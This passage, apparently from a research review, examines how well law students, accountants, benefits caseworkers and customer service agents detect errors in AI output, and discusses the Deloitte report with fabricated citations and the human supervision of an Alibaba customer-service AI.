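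Alimardani inferred verification drift from finished assignments, each handed in once. Drift is a change over time in how much a person checks, and a student whose checking faded would leave the same errors as one who never checked, ran out of time, or confirmed only that each source existed. To observe drift, a researcher would have to record how much the same people check early and late, as some studies of repeated use have done. The Law Society Journal's introduction to Alimardani's article nonetheless states that the study "revealed" verification drift.

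Encountering AI errors may also teach people to check more carefully. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) reports a survey of 380 law undergraduates. Those who had come across fabricated citations several times rated their own manual checking at 4.2 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.8 among those who had never come across one. The link could equally run the other way, because students who check more will find more fabrications, and some of the 80 who reported none may not have noticed them.

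### From students to junior staff

Schwarcz considers upper-level students "pretty good proxies for first- or second-year associates", the most junior lawyers in a firm. Firms give students real work over the summer, and new associates often work on unfamiliar subjects, as the Minnesota students did. But a partner rarely gives an associate a complete set of sources and instructions on how to use AI. Associates usually have to find the sources themselves, which creates more chances for a model to supply a false one, and they have to decide alone when to stop checking.

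The hallucination counts apply least well to newer models, which invent fewer references than the 2024 models tested. The errors in the Wollongong assignments and the revised memos depend more on how closely a person reads, so a better model may make them rarer but no easier to notice. Schwarcz expects experienced lawyers to get more from AI because they are practised at judging other people's drafts, but has not been able to test this, which would require paying 100 of them for three hours' work.

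The findings of the three studies apply less directly to paralegals, who assist lawyers without being qualified to practise, because no paralegals took part. A paralegal who checks citations every week may well spot an invented case more reliably than a student. But deciding whether a real decision supports an argument requires legal training that many paralegals lack, so they may catch fewer misrepresented cases than the students did.

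## Accountants, analysts and consultants checking figures and reports

The law student trials counted errors in finished work. No published study appears to have done the same for finance staff, or to have planted errors in AI output and reported what share accountants, auditors, bookkeepers or bank analysts caught. Researchers have instead recorded when accountants override AI suggestions, compared how much they trust different kinds of algorithm, and asked how long they spend checking.

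### When accountants override the software

The fullest field evidence comes from *Human + AI in Accounting* (2025), by Jung Ho Choi of Stanford and Chloe Xie of MIT. They surveyed 277 accountants and analysed hundreds of thousands of transactions from 79 small and mid-sized firms. The surveys took place in November 2024 and March 2025, according to *Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI* (2025), so the findings predate current models.

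The firms used software that combines language models with bookkeeping systems, as Resourceful Finance Pro's *AI in Accounting* explains. For each transaction, such as a card payment to a hardware shop, the software suggests an account in the ledger (the firm's full record of its transactions) and gives a confidence score for the suggestion.

Experience matters most when the score is low. Murray (2025), in *AI Is Reshaping Accounting Jobs by Doing the “Boring” Stuff*, reports that senior accountants tend to step in at that point, while junior staff are more likely to accept a suggestion even when the software flags it as uncertain. Seniors may be better at interpreting the scores. They may also know more about the business, such as whether a client buys tools from the hardware shop to resell. But MIT Sloan's *How generative AI can make accountants more productive* reports that accountants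 as a whole still tended to follow the AI on uncertain transactions where it suggested diverging categories.

Experienced accountants also used the software more for categorising transactions, and less for accruals, than others did. An accrual records a cost in the month it arises, before the invoice comes in, so the accountant has to judge what the firm owes.

An accountant who changes a correct category has raised a false alarm and made the ledger worse, so not every override is a caught error. Accountants who use the software's confidence scores to decide what to check will also miss errors with high scores. Suppose the software miscategorises 50 of 1,000 transactions, and 30 of those errors are among the 100 suggestions with the lowest scores. An accountant who reviews those 100 perfectly and accepts the rest catches 30 of the 50 errors, a detection rate of 60%.

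Choi and Xie found that firms using AI spread their transactions over 12% more ledger accounts and closed their monthly books 7.5 days sooner. Neither result measures whether the entries were correct. A ledger that splits travel into flights and hotels is more detailed, even if some hotel bills are recorded under flights. Firms also chose whether to adopt AI, so those that did may have differed from the rest in other ways.

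To deal with that problem, the researchers planned an experiment with about 300 accountants, assigning AI help at random. In a pilot, participants with AI categorised transactions faster and more accurately than those without. But the gain in accuracy may have come entirely from the software's good suggestions. If unaided accountants get 85 of 100 categories right and the software gets 92 right, someone who approves every suggestion unread will be more accurate than the unaided group without catching any errors.

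Gies Business (2025) describes an experiment in which accountants and auditors were more likely to trust advice from an adaptive algorithm, which learns as it goes, than from a static one, especially when the situation was hard to predict. That could be sensible if the adaptive algorithm gives better advice in such conditions. The result doesn't show whether accountants and auditors can recognise bad advice.

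### The checks finance already has

Finance departments have long had routines for catching mistakes, and staff can apply them to AI output.

| Check | What staff compare | What it can reveal | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconciliation | The ledger with a bank statement, or a report with the ledger | Missing, duplicated or altered amounts | The right amount in the wrong account |
| Matching totals | The sum of the parts with the stated total | A dropped line or mistyped figure | Errors that cancel out |
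| Recalculation | A result with a fresh calculation from the original figures | Arithmetic slips, and wrong formulas if the checker knows the right one | Wrong inputs, or a wrong method that the checker repeats |
| Second sign-off | The work with another person's knowledge and documents | Odd accounting choices and implausible claims | Anything the second person has no means of testing |

Checking an AI report against the ledger is a less independent test when AI also helps to keep the ledger. Suppose the software suggests recording a $3,000 laptop as office supplies and the bookkeeper accepts. The payment still matches the bank statement. A later AI report showing a $3,000 rise in office supplies also matches the ledger, because both contain the same mistake. The invoice would show the mistake, but someone checking the report against the ledger has no reason to open the invoice.

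A recalculation can repeat a mistake in the method. *FinanceQA* (Mateega, Georgescu and Tang, 2025) gives the example of accounts payable days, which estimates how long a company takes to pay its suppliers. The standard method uses the average amount owed over the period, while a common shortcut uses the amount owed at the end. If a company owed $40,000 at the start of the year and $60,000 at the end, with a cost of sales of $365,000, the average gives 50 days and the shortcut gives 60. A reviewer who enters the year-end figure into the same formula will get 60 again and approve it.

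Mateega and colleagues also argue that checking an analysis often takes longer than doing it from scratch, because the analyst has to confirm each number, decide whether it belongs in the calculation and look for numbers that are missing. They did not time anyone, so this is a claim about working practice, but it does explain why finance staff can't rely on confirming the figures on the page, which would not reveal an omitted debt.

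### A cost comment whose figures are all correct

Each month, finance staff compare costs with the budget and write short comments explaining the differences, which they call variances. In this hypothetical example, a courier firm budgets $40,000 for diesel in October, enough for 20,000 litres at $2 each. An AI assistant with access to the budget and the ledger drafts this comment:

"Fuel cost $46,000 against a budget of $40,000, an overspend of $6,000 (15%), driven by higher diesel prices."

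The ledger shows $46,000 and the budget file shows $40,000, a difference of $6,000, or 15% of the budget. The fuel costs of the firm's depots add up to the stated total. Every arithmetic check passes, but the stated cause is wrong. The ledger records only how much the firm spent, so it can't confirm or contradict a claim about prices.

To test the cause, the reviewer needs the supplier's invoices. They show 23,000 litres at $2 each, so the price was exactly as budgeted. Accountants split a variance like this into two parts:

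Price effect = (actual price − budgeted price) × actual litres = $0 × 23,000 = $0

Volume effect = (actual litres − budgeted litres) × budgeted price = 3,000 × $2 = $6,000

The reviewer would still be wrong to replace "higher diesel prices" with "higher fuel use", because the delivery notes show that 3,000 of the litres arrived on 29 September. Nobody had made an accrual for them, so the bookkeeper recorded the cost in October, when the invoice came. The deliveries made in October were exactly on budget, and September's recorded costs were $6,000 too low.

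A manager who believed the original comment might raise delivery charges or increase the fuel budget for the rest of the year. The right response is to move $6,000 back to September and find out why the accrual was missing. Someone who knows that the firm buys diesel at a fixed price would probably question the comment at once. A second approver who receives only the comment and the ledger would repeat the same sums and sign. The firm could fix this by requiring a supporting document for every stated cause, though each comment would then take more work.

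Finance leaders interviewed for *The Emerging Economics of Agentic AI in the Finance Function* (Permenter and Bindels, 2026) describe similar problems. They often mention outputs that draw on the wrong data or look plausible until an expert examines them, and rarely mention dramatic failures. Yet a speaker quoted in Global Finance says chief financial officers are comfortable using AI for commentary and very uncomfortable letting it change ledger entries. Caution about the ledger makes sense, but finance's arithmetic checks help least with commentary.

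### Deloitte's report to the Australian government

Consultants' reports contain many claims that staff can't check against a ledger. In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, an IT system that automatically penalises jobseekers. The contract was worth A$439,000, or about US$290,000, according to Storyboard18's *Deloitte to repay Australian govt over flawed $440,000 report aided by AI*. Deloitte's report, dated 4 July 2025, cited academic papers that did not exist and a made-up quotation from a Federal Court judgment, as Paoli (2025) reported in Fortune.

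Christopher Rudge, a welfare law researcher at the University of Sydney, identified the errors, according to SightsIn Plus. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations later released emails that include a journalist's enquiry passing on a welfare academic's concerns. The enquiry listed works that the report attributed to Lisa Burton Crawford, including a book about the welfare agency Centrelink, with a publisher, year and page numbers. The footnote would look normal to a general reader, but a specialist is likely to know the main books in the field and so would have good reason to search a library catalogue for an unfamiliar title.

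The Australian Financial Review published the story on 22 August, seven weeks after the date on the report. Five days later, its journalist sent the department more questions, about court citations. One of the errors involved *Deanna Amato v Commonwealth*, a real case about automated welfare debts. Storyboard18 describes the case as fabricated, but the other accounts describe an invented quotation. A reviewer who looked up only the case name would have found it and might not have checked the quotation.

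The department posted a corrected version on 3 October that removed more than a dozen errors, according to Region. BusinessNow.mt reports that the new version included a disclosure, missing from the original, that Deloitte had used tools based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Deloitte agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee, which CFO Dive put at about $60,000, roughly a fifth of the contract.

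As with the court filings, the public accounts don't show how many errors Deloitte's staff removed before publication, or whether AI produced every error that remained. Jack Castonguay, who teaches accounting at Hofstra University, told CFO Dive that firms should review AI output as if an intern or new hire had prepared it. Reviewing the references that way would have been enough here, because a supervisor could have asked whoever ran the AI tool for a copy of the cited book, just as they could ask an intern.

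### How much time checking takes

Surveys from 2026 suggest that finance staff spend many hours checking AI output, though companies that sell finance software paid for the most detailed ones. The research firm IDC surveyed 2,275 finance leaders for Sage, an accounting software company. IDC interviewed them by phone in February, at companies with 20 to 1,999 employees, according to Sage's press release, *Finance Leaders say AI ROI is being eroded by trust gaps* (2026).

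IDC asked respondents how much time they spent each week checking, validating or reconfirming outputs from "AI or automated systems". The average was about 12.9 hours, which IDC estimated from the midpoints of the time bands respondents chose. Some may have counted only their own hours, and others their whole leadership team's. The question also covered older automation, so language models may account for only part of the total.

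In answer to a separate question, respondents said they spent an average of about 26% of the time saved through AI, or 2.6 hours of every ten, reconstructing how outputs came about, for example by tracing the data and assumptions behind them. Sage's publicity changed the meaning of this figure. The press release gives 26% as the share of finance leaders who say the effort of explaining AI outputs consumes the expected gains, rather than as a share of the time saved. Sage's web page, *The emerging economics of AI in finance*, applies the 26% to verification, explanation and reconstruction together, although the question covered only reconstruction.

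In October, *Finance Teams Now Spend a Quarter of Their Week Fact-Checking AI* (Datarails, 2026) reported an unrelated figure of 26%, the share of working time that finance teams spend verifying or correcting AI output. That is about ten hours of a 40-hour week. Datarails, another finance software company, surveyed 270 finance leaders at large US companies. *CFOs spend 26% of time checking AI outputs, survey finds* (Bacudo, 2026) reported that only 8% said checking took more than half their time, and only 5% trusted AI to produce reports for the board without human review.

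These figures don't show whether checking cancels out the time AI saves, as Yuvaraj suspects it often does for lawyers. Finding out would require comparing the total time for the same work with and without AI, as in the law student trial. A survey by Alliance Manchester Business School provides slightly more relevant evidence. Of the accounting professionals surveyed, 74% said generative AI speeds up their tasks, but only 22% reported a substantial increase in their overall work rate. Checking could explain part of the gap, but so could the fact that AI helps with only some of an accountant's tasks.

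ANI's *93% of Finance Professionals Question AI Insights* (2026) reports a survey by two accountancy bodies in which 93% of finance professionals had concerns about the integrity of AI-generated insights and 72% had basic or no generative AI skills. But worried people don't necessarily intervene. In Choi and Xie's survey, 62% of accountants were concerned about AI errors, yet the transaction records showed that accountants tended to follow the software even when its confidence was low.

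## Benefits caseworkers given right and wrong suggestions

Unlike the studies of lawyers and accountants, the experiment with benefits caseworkers in *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) used wrong answers that the researchers had chosen themselves.

The 125 participants worked for nonprofit organisations in the Los Angeles area that help people claim public benefits. The experiment covered the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP, or food stamps), which California calls CalFresh. Government staff decide who receives SNAP, while these caseworkers advise people before and during an application. The participants had about four years' experience on average. Caseworkers like them often cover a dozen or more programmes, so few can know the rules of each one well. If a caseworker wrongly tells someone that they don't qualify, that person may never apply,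 and then no official will see the mistake.

### How the experiment worked

Between May and July 2025, each caseworker took an online test of 45 multiple-choice questions. GPT-4 had drafted the questions from federal records of common mistakes in SNAP cases, and at least two experts who audit such cases confirmed each answer. Every question came with a short client profile. In one, the client wants to deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment from their income. The rules allow this only if the client is at least 60 or disabled. Each question had four or five options, so guessing would score 20% to 25%. The researchers asked participants not to use outside help such as Google or a chatbot.

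Thirty-one caseworkers, chosen at random, saw only the questions. The other 94 also saw a suggestion from a simulated chatbot beside each question, which appeared gradually as if being typed. The researchers had already collected answers from GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two 2024 models, and reviewed them with the SNAP experts. They kept the most helpful right answer to each question and, where they had one, the most plausible wrong answer. They then set how many of the 45 suggestions would be wrong for each participant, from none to 21, so the simulated chatbot was between 53% and 100% accurate.

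This experiment measured how caseworkers perform at different levels of chatbot accuracy. If an employer finds that a new model answers 90% of local questions correctly, they can look up how caseworkers did with suggestions of about that accuracy. A trial of a live chatbot would have measured the effect of one model in 2025, and the result would have become outdated along with the model.

The wrong answers may become outdated, since newer models could make different mistakes, but current models do make plausible errors about benefits. *GT-FENG* (Feng, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave 41% of the federal poverty level as Oklahoma's income limit for parents on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme. The figure was wrong for July 2025, the date in question, but it matched Iowa's limit and two of Oklahoma's earlier ones, so a caseworker who half remembered an old limit might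 find it familiar. Feng put 153 Medicaid questions to each of nine models, most of them open-weight, and in 981 of the 1,377 cases the model gave the same wrong figure twice. Tools that look up the rules should do better. The nonprofit Code for America (2026) is building one with Anthropic for government caseworkers who handle SNAP.

### Scores with and without suggestions

Caseworkers who saw no suggestions answered 49% of the questions correctly. Those who saw the best suggestions reached about 76%.

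| Accuracy of the suggestions | Average accuracy in the group | Caseworkers | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No suggestions | – | 31 | 49% |
| 53–73% | 63% | 26 | 57% |
| 80–93% | 87% | 17 | 73% |
| 96–100% | 98% | 51 | 76% |

All three groups given suggestions scored higher than the unaided caseworkers, but on this test human review made the final answers less accurate than the chatbot's suggestions. A participant who copied every suggestion would have scored 63%, 87% or 98% on average, depending on the group.

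### The effect of a wrong suggestion

The researchers also compared answers question by question. Of the study's 89 questions, 35 appeared with a wrong suggestion for at least some participants. Those 35 were harder than the rest, and unaided caseworkers got 38% of them right. The researchers labelled each question easy, medium or hard according to how well the unaided group did on it.

| Questions | With a wrong suggestion | With no suggestion | With a right suggestion |
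|---|---|---|---|
| All 35 | 18.5% correct | 38% | 72.9% |
| Easy (4) | 29.7% | 75% | 85.4% |
| Medium (11) | 22.2% | 53.9% | 79.1% |
| Hard (20) | 13.2% | 22.4% | 67.7% |

A right suggestion nearly doubled caseworkers' accuracy, and a wrong one halved it. Caseworkers given a wrong suggestion still answered correctly 18.5% of the time, so they rejected at least that share of the wrong suggestions. The true share is higher, because some caseworkers will have rejected the suggestion and then chosen another wrong option.

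On hard questions, unaided caseworkers scored 22.4%, about what guessing would produce, so the drop to 13.2% with wrong suggestions may be mostly a loss of lucky guesses. On easy questions, three-quarters of unaided caseworkers answered correctly, but fewer than a third did when the chatbot suggested a wrong answer. Many caseworkers must have given up an answer they would otherwise have got right.

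Gosciak and colleagues describe the fall on easy questions as about two-thirds, but the drop from 75% to 29.7% is closer to 60%, and it is based on only four questions. The sorting method also exaggerates the drop a little, because a question could end up in the easy group partly because the unaided caseworkers got lucky. Three questions that the researchers chose in advance for every participant avoid this problem. Caseworkers got 58% of those right with no suggestion, 82% with a right one and 25% with a wrong one, so wrong suggestions still lowered accuracy a lot.

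### Telling a good chatbot from a bad one

After the test, the caseworkers estimated what share of the suggestions had been right. Their estimates were almost unrelated to the true figures (a correlation of 0.04), so a caseworker who had seen 21 wrong suggestions was about as likely to rate the chatbot highly as one who had seen none. The average estimate was 76%, while the true average was about 86%. Nobody told them whether their answers were correct, so they had only their own knowledge to judge by.

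Caseworkers also followed good and bad chatbots at much the same rate. They said they had used about 70% of the suggestions, and their recorded agreement did not differ significantly by chatbot quality or between the start and end of the test. Past agreement was a better predictor, as a caseworker was 0.7 percentage points more likely to accept the next suggestion for each additional percentage point of earlier agreement.

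The median time per question was 37 seconds with suggestions and 38 seconds without. Each suggestion supplied an answer but also gave caseworkers an extra paragraph to read, so they probably spent less time working out the answer themselves.

Caseworkers' scores were only weakly related to their years of experience. They were more strongly related to trust in the chatbot, with each extra point of accuracy that a caseworker attributed to it associated with a score 0.27 points higher. Even the weakest chatbot was about as accurate as an unaided caseworker, so people who followed the suggestions more often tended to score higher without being better at judging them. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) reports an experiment on searching for information in which trust in a chatbot raised people's accuracy when its answer was right and lowered it when the answer was wrong.

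An employer therefore can't learn much about a tool's accuracy by asking staff whether they find it reliable. Staff opinion was also a poor guide in a trial with Colorado's unemployment insurance adjudicators, who decide whether people qualify for payments. In *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) gave them a tool that drafts follow-up questions for claimants and employers. The adjudicators rated it highly, but on real past cases the tool improved neither the quality nor the speed of their work compared with a control group.

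### The underreliance plateau

Caseworkers' accuracy began to lag behind the chatbot's when the chatbot was around 80% accurate, and the gap became pronounced above 90%. Gosciak and colleagues call this the "AI underreliance plateau", meaning that people consistently perform worse than the AI helping them. Between the middle and top groups, the accuracy of the suggestions rose by 11 percentage points, while caseworkers' accuracy rose by 3. Even when every suggestion was right, caseworkers answered only 65% of the hard questions correctly.

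If all the suggestions are right, a caseworker's score is the share of suggestions they accept. A caseworker who accepts three-quarters of them scores 75%, and no improvement to the chatbot can raise that. In the top group, the average caseworker got about 11 of the 45 questions wrong, although only about one suggestion in 45 was wrong. Almost all of these errors came from rejecting a right suggestion.

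Caseworkers' scores may not actually plateau. The researchers also fitted a straight line to the scores, in which each extra point of chatbot accuracy adds 0.57 points to a caseworker's score. On that line, caseworkers keep improving, but the gap between their accuracy and the chatbot's still widens from about 2 points with the worst chatbot to 22 with a perfect one. The scores of the more attentive participants fit a plateau better, at 76.1% in the middle group and 76.6% in the top one. The middle group had only 17 caseworkers, too few to tell whether accuracy levels off or just rises slowly.

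Gosciak and colleagues attributed the gap to a lack of trust but did not test this. Nava PBC, the company whose chatbot inspired the experiment, reported that caseworkers in a separate pilot skipped the chatbot because they felt they already knew the answer, feared that its rules were out of date or preferred to check official websites. These are reasons for not opening a chatbot, but similar doubts could lead someone to ignore a suggestion already on the screen. Some doubt was reasonable, since participants in the experiment did not know how accurate their chatbot was.

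The researchers consider unused right answers a much larger problem than accepted wrong ones, given how chatbots may improve. Caseworkers in the top group did ignore right suggestions more often than they accepted wrong ones. But a caseworker who ignores a right suggestion usually gives the client the same advice they would have given without the chatbot, while one who accepts a wrong suggestion may give worse advice.

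### How accurate a chatbot has to be

The question-level results make it possible to estimate the accuracy at which a chatbot stops doing harm. If *a* is the share of suggestions that are right, the expected accuracy of caseworkers on the 35 questions is:

a × 0.73 + (1 − a) × 0.185

The first part covers questions with a right suggestion, of which caseworkers got 73% correct, and the second covers those with a wrong one. The chatbot breaks even when the total equals the 0.38 that caseworkers scored unaided:

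a = (0.38 − 0.185) ÷ (0.73 − 0.185) = 0.36

On these questions, a chatbot that was right only 36% of the time would leave caseworkers no worse off. The threshold is low because they knew so few of the answers to begin with. For easy questions, the same calculation gives a much higher one:

a = (0.75 − 0.297) ÷ (0.854 − 0.297) = 0.81

The break-even point is about 56% for medium questions and 17% for hard ones. For the whole 45-question test, the researchers' straight line implies about 48%. That fits the observed scores, since caseworkers with the least accurate chatbot (53%) did roughly as well as those with none.

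The calculation assumes that caseworkers accept suggestions at the same rate however good the chatbot is. If they trusted a better chatbot more, the 0.73 and 0.185 would change along with *a*. The steady agreement rate supports the assumption, although agreement with the weakest chatbots was slightly lower on average. But the test took only about half an hour and gave no feedback. Over several months, caseworkers might see applications fail and learn to ignore a bad chatbot, which would limit its harm, but they might also stop questioning a good one.

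Chatbots may be able to meet the 81% threshold for easy questions, because the models made fewer mistakes on them. The researchers used a wrong suggestion for 4 of the 31 easy questions, compared with 20 of the 30 hard ones. If a chatbot were right on 95% of easy questions, caseworkers using it would get about 83% of them correct, up from 75% unaided. If it were right on only 75%, they would get about 71% and be better off without it. An employer can't tell which of these applies from a single overall accuracy figure, so it makes sense to test a chatbot separately on the routine questions that staff already answer well.

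### How well the results apply to daily work

The biggest difference from ordinary casework is that participants were not supposed to look anything up. They could compare a suggestion only with what they already knew, so the results don't show how many errors they would catch with the rules available. In their normal work, 63% use Google at least once a day, and 37% consult a policy manual at least once a week. They would catch more errors with access to the rules if they checked them. But on the easy questions, many accepted a wrong answer that they could have corrected from memory, and someone who sees nothing wrong with an answer has little reason to open the manual. The suggestions also came without citations, and the researchers are now studying whether adding citations improves accuracy.

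Multiple choice made the task easier in one respect, because the right answer was always on the screen and could jog a caseworker's memory. In ordinary use, a caseworker may see only the chatbot's wrong answer. Nava's real chatbot also did better with multiple choice, getting 85% of the study's questions right, compared with 76% when the researchers removed the options. Because the researchers had selected the most helpful right suggestions and the most plausible wrong ones, a typical chatbot answer would probably help less when right and mislead less when wrong.

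Midway through the test, 37% of participants failed an attention check that told them to select a particular answer. If they were clicking through without reading, they could have made caseworkers in general look worse at spotting errors. But the 79 who passed had nearly the same results on the 35 questions: 39% correct with no suggestion, 73% with a right one and 21% with a wrong one. Their accuracy on easy questions fell even more steeply, from 79% to 24%. Carelessness therefore explains little of the effect. The researchers kept everyone in the main analysis because caseworkers also face competing demands on their attention at work.

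Caseworkers may also use a chatbot much less than the experiment required. In *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, Chen, Esposito and colleagues describe a 14-week pilot of Nava's chatbot with 61 caseworkers at six organisations in Los Angeles County. About 65% of those with access used it, sending an average of 14 prompts each, or one a week, and use declined over time. They also estimate that the chatbot improves caseworkers' accuracy by an average of 40%. This appears to be a relative figure based on the experiment, where suggestions raised the average score by 21 percentage points from 49%. The estimate doesn't measure how often caseworkers in the pilot, who were advising real clients, noticed that the chatbot was wrong.

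## Customer service agents handling live chats

Customer service agents often judge AI suggestions while several customers wait for replies, whereas the benefits caseworkers answered test questions with no client waiting. The agents do have better sources to check against, including order records and the company's written procedures. Researchers have run experiments on millions of these chats, but they recorded how customers reacted rather than whether the answers were right.

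### Suggested replies at Alibaba

*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on Taobao, the main shopping site of the Chinese company Alibaba. It ran from 23 January to 19 February 2024 and included 5,940 agents with less than a year's experience. Alibaba gave 2,895 of them, chosen at random, an assistant built on its Qwen language models. The data cover 2.56 million chats, including those from the four weeks before the experiment.

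The assistant showed the agent one line diagnosing the customer's issue and another proposing a solution. For example, the diagnosis might be that the customer was asking about the status of an exchange, and the solution might be an offer to speed up the exchange. Agents could send a suggestion with one click, edit it first or ignore it.

Agents used suggestions in 21.5% of chats, sending them unchanged in 17.1% and edited in 4.4%. About 18% of agents never used the assistant, and 6% used it in every chat. Use rose over the four weeks, and almost all of the increase came from unedited messages. Agents may have been checking less, or they may have learnt which suggestions they could trust.

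Access to the assistant cut the time agents took to identify the issue by 7.9% and shortened chats by 1.1%. Customer ratings rose by 0.04 points on a five-point scale. The share of customers who came back with the same problem within three days did not change, which Ni and colleagues attribute to Alibaba's procedures. The assistant could help agents explain a refund rule but gave them no new authority to grant refunds.

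The averages hide large differences between agents, whom the researchers ranked by their customer ratings in the four weeks before the experiment.

| | Lowest-rated fifth | Highest-rated fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Chats in which agents used a suggestion | 39.3% | 18.3% |
| Effect of access on time to identify the issue | −6.4% | −3.9% |
| Effect on length of chat | −5.7% | No clear change |
| Effect on customer rating | +0.81 points | −0.28 points |
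| Effect on repeat contacts within three days | No change | +0.9 percentage points |

The estimated effects on ratings may be too large in both directions because, as with the law students' memos, very low and very high scores tend to drift back towards the average. A comparison with similar agents in the control group would remove this drift, but the researchers' model has only one time trend for all five groups, so its estimate of the assistant's benefit could include an ordinary rebound. The lowest-rated agents with the assistant improved by 0.80 points, almost the same as the estimated effect, which would mean that similar agents without it hardly rebounded at all.

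The highest-rated agents may have done worse with the assistant for reasons unrelated to wrong suggestions. When they used it, they spent more time in other customers' chats and replied more slowly later in a conversation, and more of their customers came back within ten minutes. Ni and colleagues think the assistant disrupted a way of working that was already effective for these agents, though they don't regard this as proven.

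### Did agents notice wrong diagnoses?

The Alibaba records provide one rough test of whether agents check the suggestions. Agents record the type of issue, such as a refund or a repair, at the end of each chat. Ni and colleagues compared this with the type the suggestion implied. Agents used the suggestion in 22.8% of chats where the two types matched and 19.1% where they did not.

If every mismatch were an error, and ignoring a suggestion meant judging it wrong, the agents would have detected 81% of the wrong suggestions but also rejected 77% of the correct ones. That is little better than ignoring about four suggestions in five at random.

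But neither assumption holds. Agents may ignore a correct suggestion because they prefer their own words. The researchers identified issue types from keywords and counted some vague suggestions, such as "How may I help you?", as mismatches. An agent misled by a wrong diagnosis might also record the wrong type, which would count as a match. A suggestion can also identify a refund request correctly but give the wrong deadline.

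The gap was about as small for the highest-rated agents (4.2 percentage points) as for the lowest-rated (3.4), so there is no sign that better-rated agents were better at spotting errors. The highest-rated agents also decided faster, taking 6.4 seconds on average compared with 7.7 for the lowest-rated. Either is enough time to compare two lines with the customer's last message, but rarely enough to look up a procedure.

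Alibaba surveyed 834 agents five months later, and two-thirds said they tended to follow suggestions when they were busy, while 9% said they did so when work was light. But the experiment's records show that agents used suggestions slightly less when they had more chats open, by 0.6 percentage points for each extra chat.

### Following suggestions more over time

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 agents, mostly working from the Philippines, who provided technical support for a large American software company. The company introduced an assistant based on an early GPT model, mainly in late 2020 and early 2021. It suggested replies and linked to internal technical documents, which agents could check the suggestions against. Agents also had more time to check, since chats averaged about 40 minutes, compared with under 8 at Alibaba.

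Agents resolved 15% more issues per hour with the assistant, and the least skilled fifth resolved 36% more. The most skilled agents did not resolve more issues per hour, and their resolution rates and customer satisfaction fell slightly.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured adherence as the share of suggestions that an agent adopted, which averaged 38%. The company that supplied the assistant counted a suggestion as adopted if the agent copied it or typed something very similar. Experienced agents followed fewer suggestions at first, but by the end of the study adherence was similar across levels of experience and skill. The best agents therefore came to follow more suggestions, even though the assistant slightly lowered the quality of their conversations.

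Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the assistant distracted these agents or tempted them to take the easier option. But adherence doesn't show whether an agent checked anything. An agent who confirms the answer in the linked document before pasting the suggestion gets the same score as one who pastes it unread. An agent who learns the answer from the suggestion but rewords it may count as having ignored the suggestion.

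The measure can also count matches that the assistant didn't cause. The assistant's developers trained it partly on top agents' conversations, so a top agent might type much the same sentence without looking at the suggestion. That could raise the level of adherence among the best agents, though it wouldn't by itself explain the increase. The study also didn't trace the fall in quality to particular suggestions, so it can't show that the agents were accepting wrong ones.

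### What call-centre staff correct

Interviews give a better idea of which errors staff notice. *Customer Service Representative's Perception of the AI Assistant* (Qin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 13 people who answer calls for a power company in southern China. Their software transcribes each call as it happens, labels the caller's emotions and fills in parts of the form staff complete for each call.

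| Output | Errors staff described | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | Phone numbers in fragments, confusion between words that sound alike, trouble with strong accents and Cantonese | Type the number themselves and rely on what they heard |
| Transcript of a long call | Text that stops after 10 or 15 minutes of a 30-minute call | Work without the missing part |
| Address and local supply unit | Wrong or incomplete entries | Select the address again and add details |
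| Summary of the request | Wordy text that doesn't use the company's standard terms | Cut and reword it, or write a new one |
| Emotion label | Normal loud speech labelled as a bad attitude | Ignore it |

Someone who has just heard the call can easily notice most of these errors. The supply unit is riskier because the software derives it from the address and the company uses it to assign the job. A wrong unit can look normal on the form. One team leader said that accepting the default suggestions without checking them would lead to "many errors".

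Staff also use the transcript when they cannot remember or did not hear what a caller said, so they cannot check it from memory. One interviewee scrolls back to find addresses that callers gave earlier, and once finished a call by reading the transcript after a headset stopped playing sound. In both situations, staff can check the details independently only by reading them back to the caller. The interviews come from a single call centre, and nobody counted how many errors staff corrected or missed.

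### Supervising an AI that talks to customers

Later in 2024, Taobao tested a system that replied to customers directly. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, describe a 17-day experiment that August with 647 workers. Alibaba randomly assigned 302 of them to supervise the AI alongside their usual chats, while the other 345 served as controls and handled every chat themselves. For the supervisors, the procedure was as follows:

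1. A simple chatbot sorts the enquiry and passes it on if it can't resolve it.
2. The system labels the chat as eligible for the AI if it concerns a standard issue. Fewer than 10% of chats qualified, and the worker handled the rest.
3. In an eligible chat, the AI uses the order details and chat history to identify the issue, asks the customer questions and follows Alibaba's procedures to propose a solution. The worker can watch on a separate screen.
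4. Two monitoring programs run throughout. One looks for signs of frustration in the customer's messages, and the other for requests beyond the AI's abilities. Either can transfer the chat to the worker, who can also take over unprompted.
5. After a takeover, the worker finishes the chat.

Supervisors' eligible chats were about 15% shorter than those of controls, but received ratings 0.41 points lower. Their other chats received slightly higher ratings, probably because the AI gave supervisors more time for those customers.

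To see what the takeovers achieved, the researchers matched 11,069 AI chats with similar ones that control workers had handled alone.

| What happened | Share of AI chats | Length | Rating | Repeat contact within seven days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program flagged a request beyond the AI | 44.1% | +21% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Program flagged frustration | 8.6% | +50% | −0.93 | +6 percentage points |
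| Worker took over unprompted | 12.3% | +10% | −0.52 | −3.2 percentage points (weak evidence) |
| Nobody took over | 35.0% | −48% | −0.86 | No clear change |

The lengths differ from the paper's percentages, which are logarithmic differences and overstate the time saved when nobody took over.

The programs prompted about four in five takeovers. Workers who took over after a flag for a difficult request did as well as workers who had handled the whole chat, but they took longer. Takeovers after a frustration flag went badly. When workers took over on their own initiative, results were better than after a frustration flag, but ratings were lower than after a flag for a difficult request.

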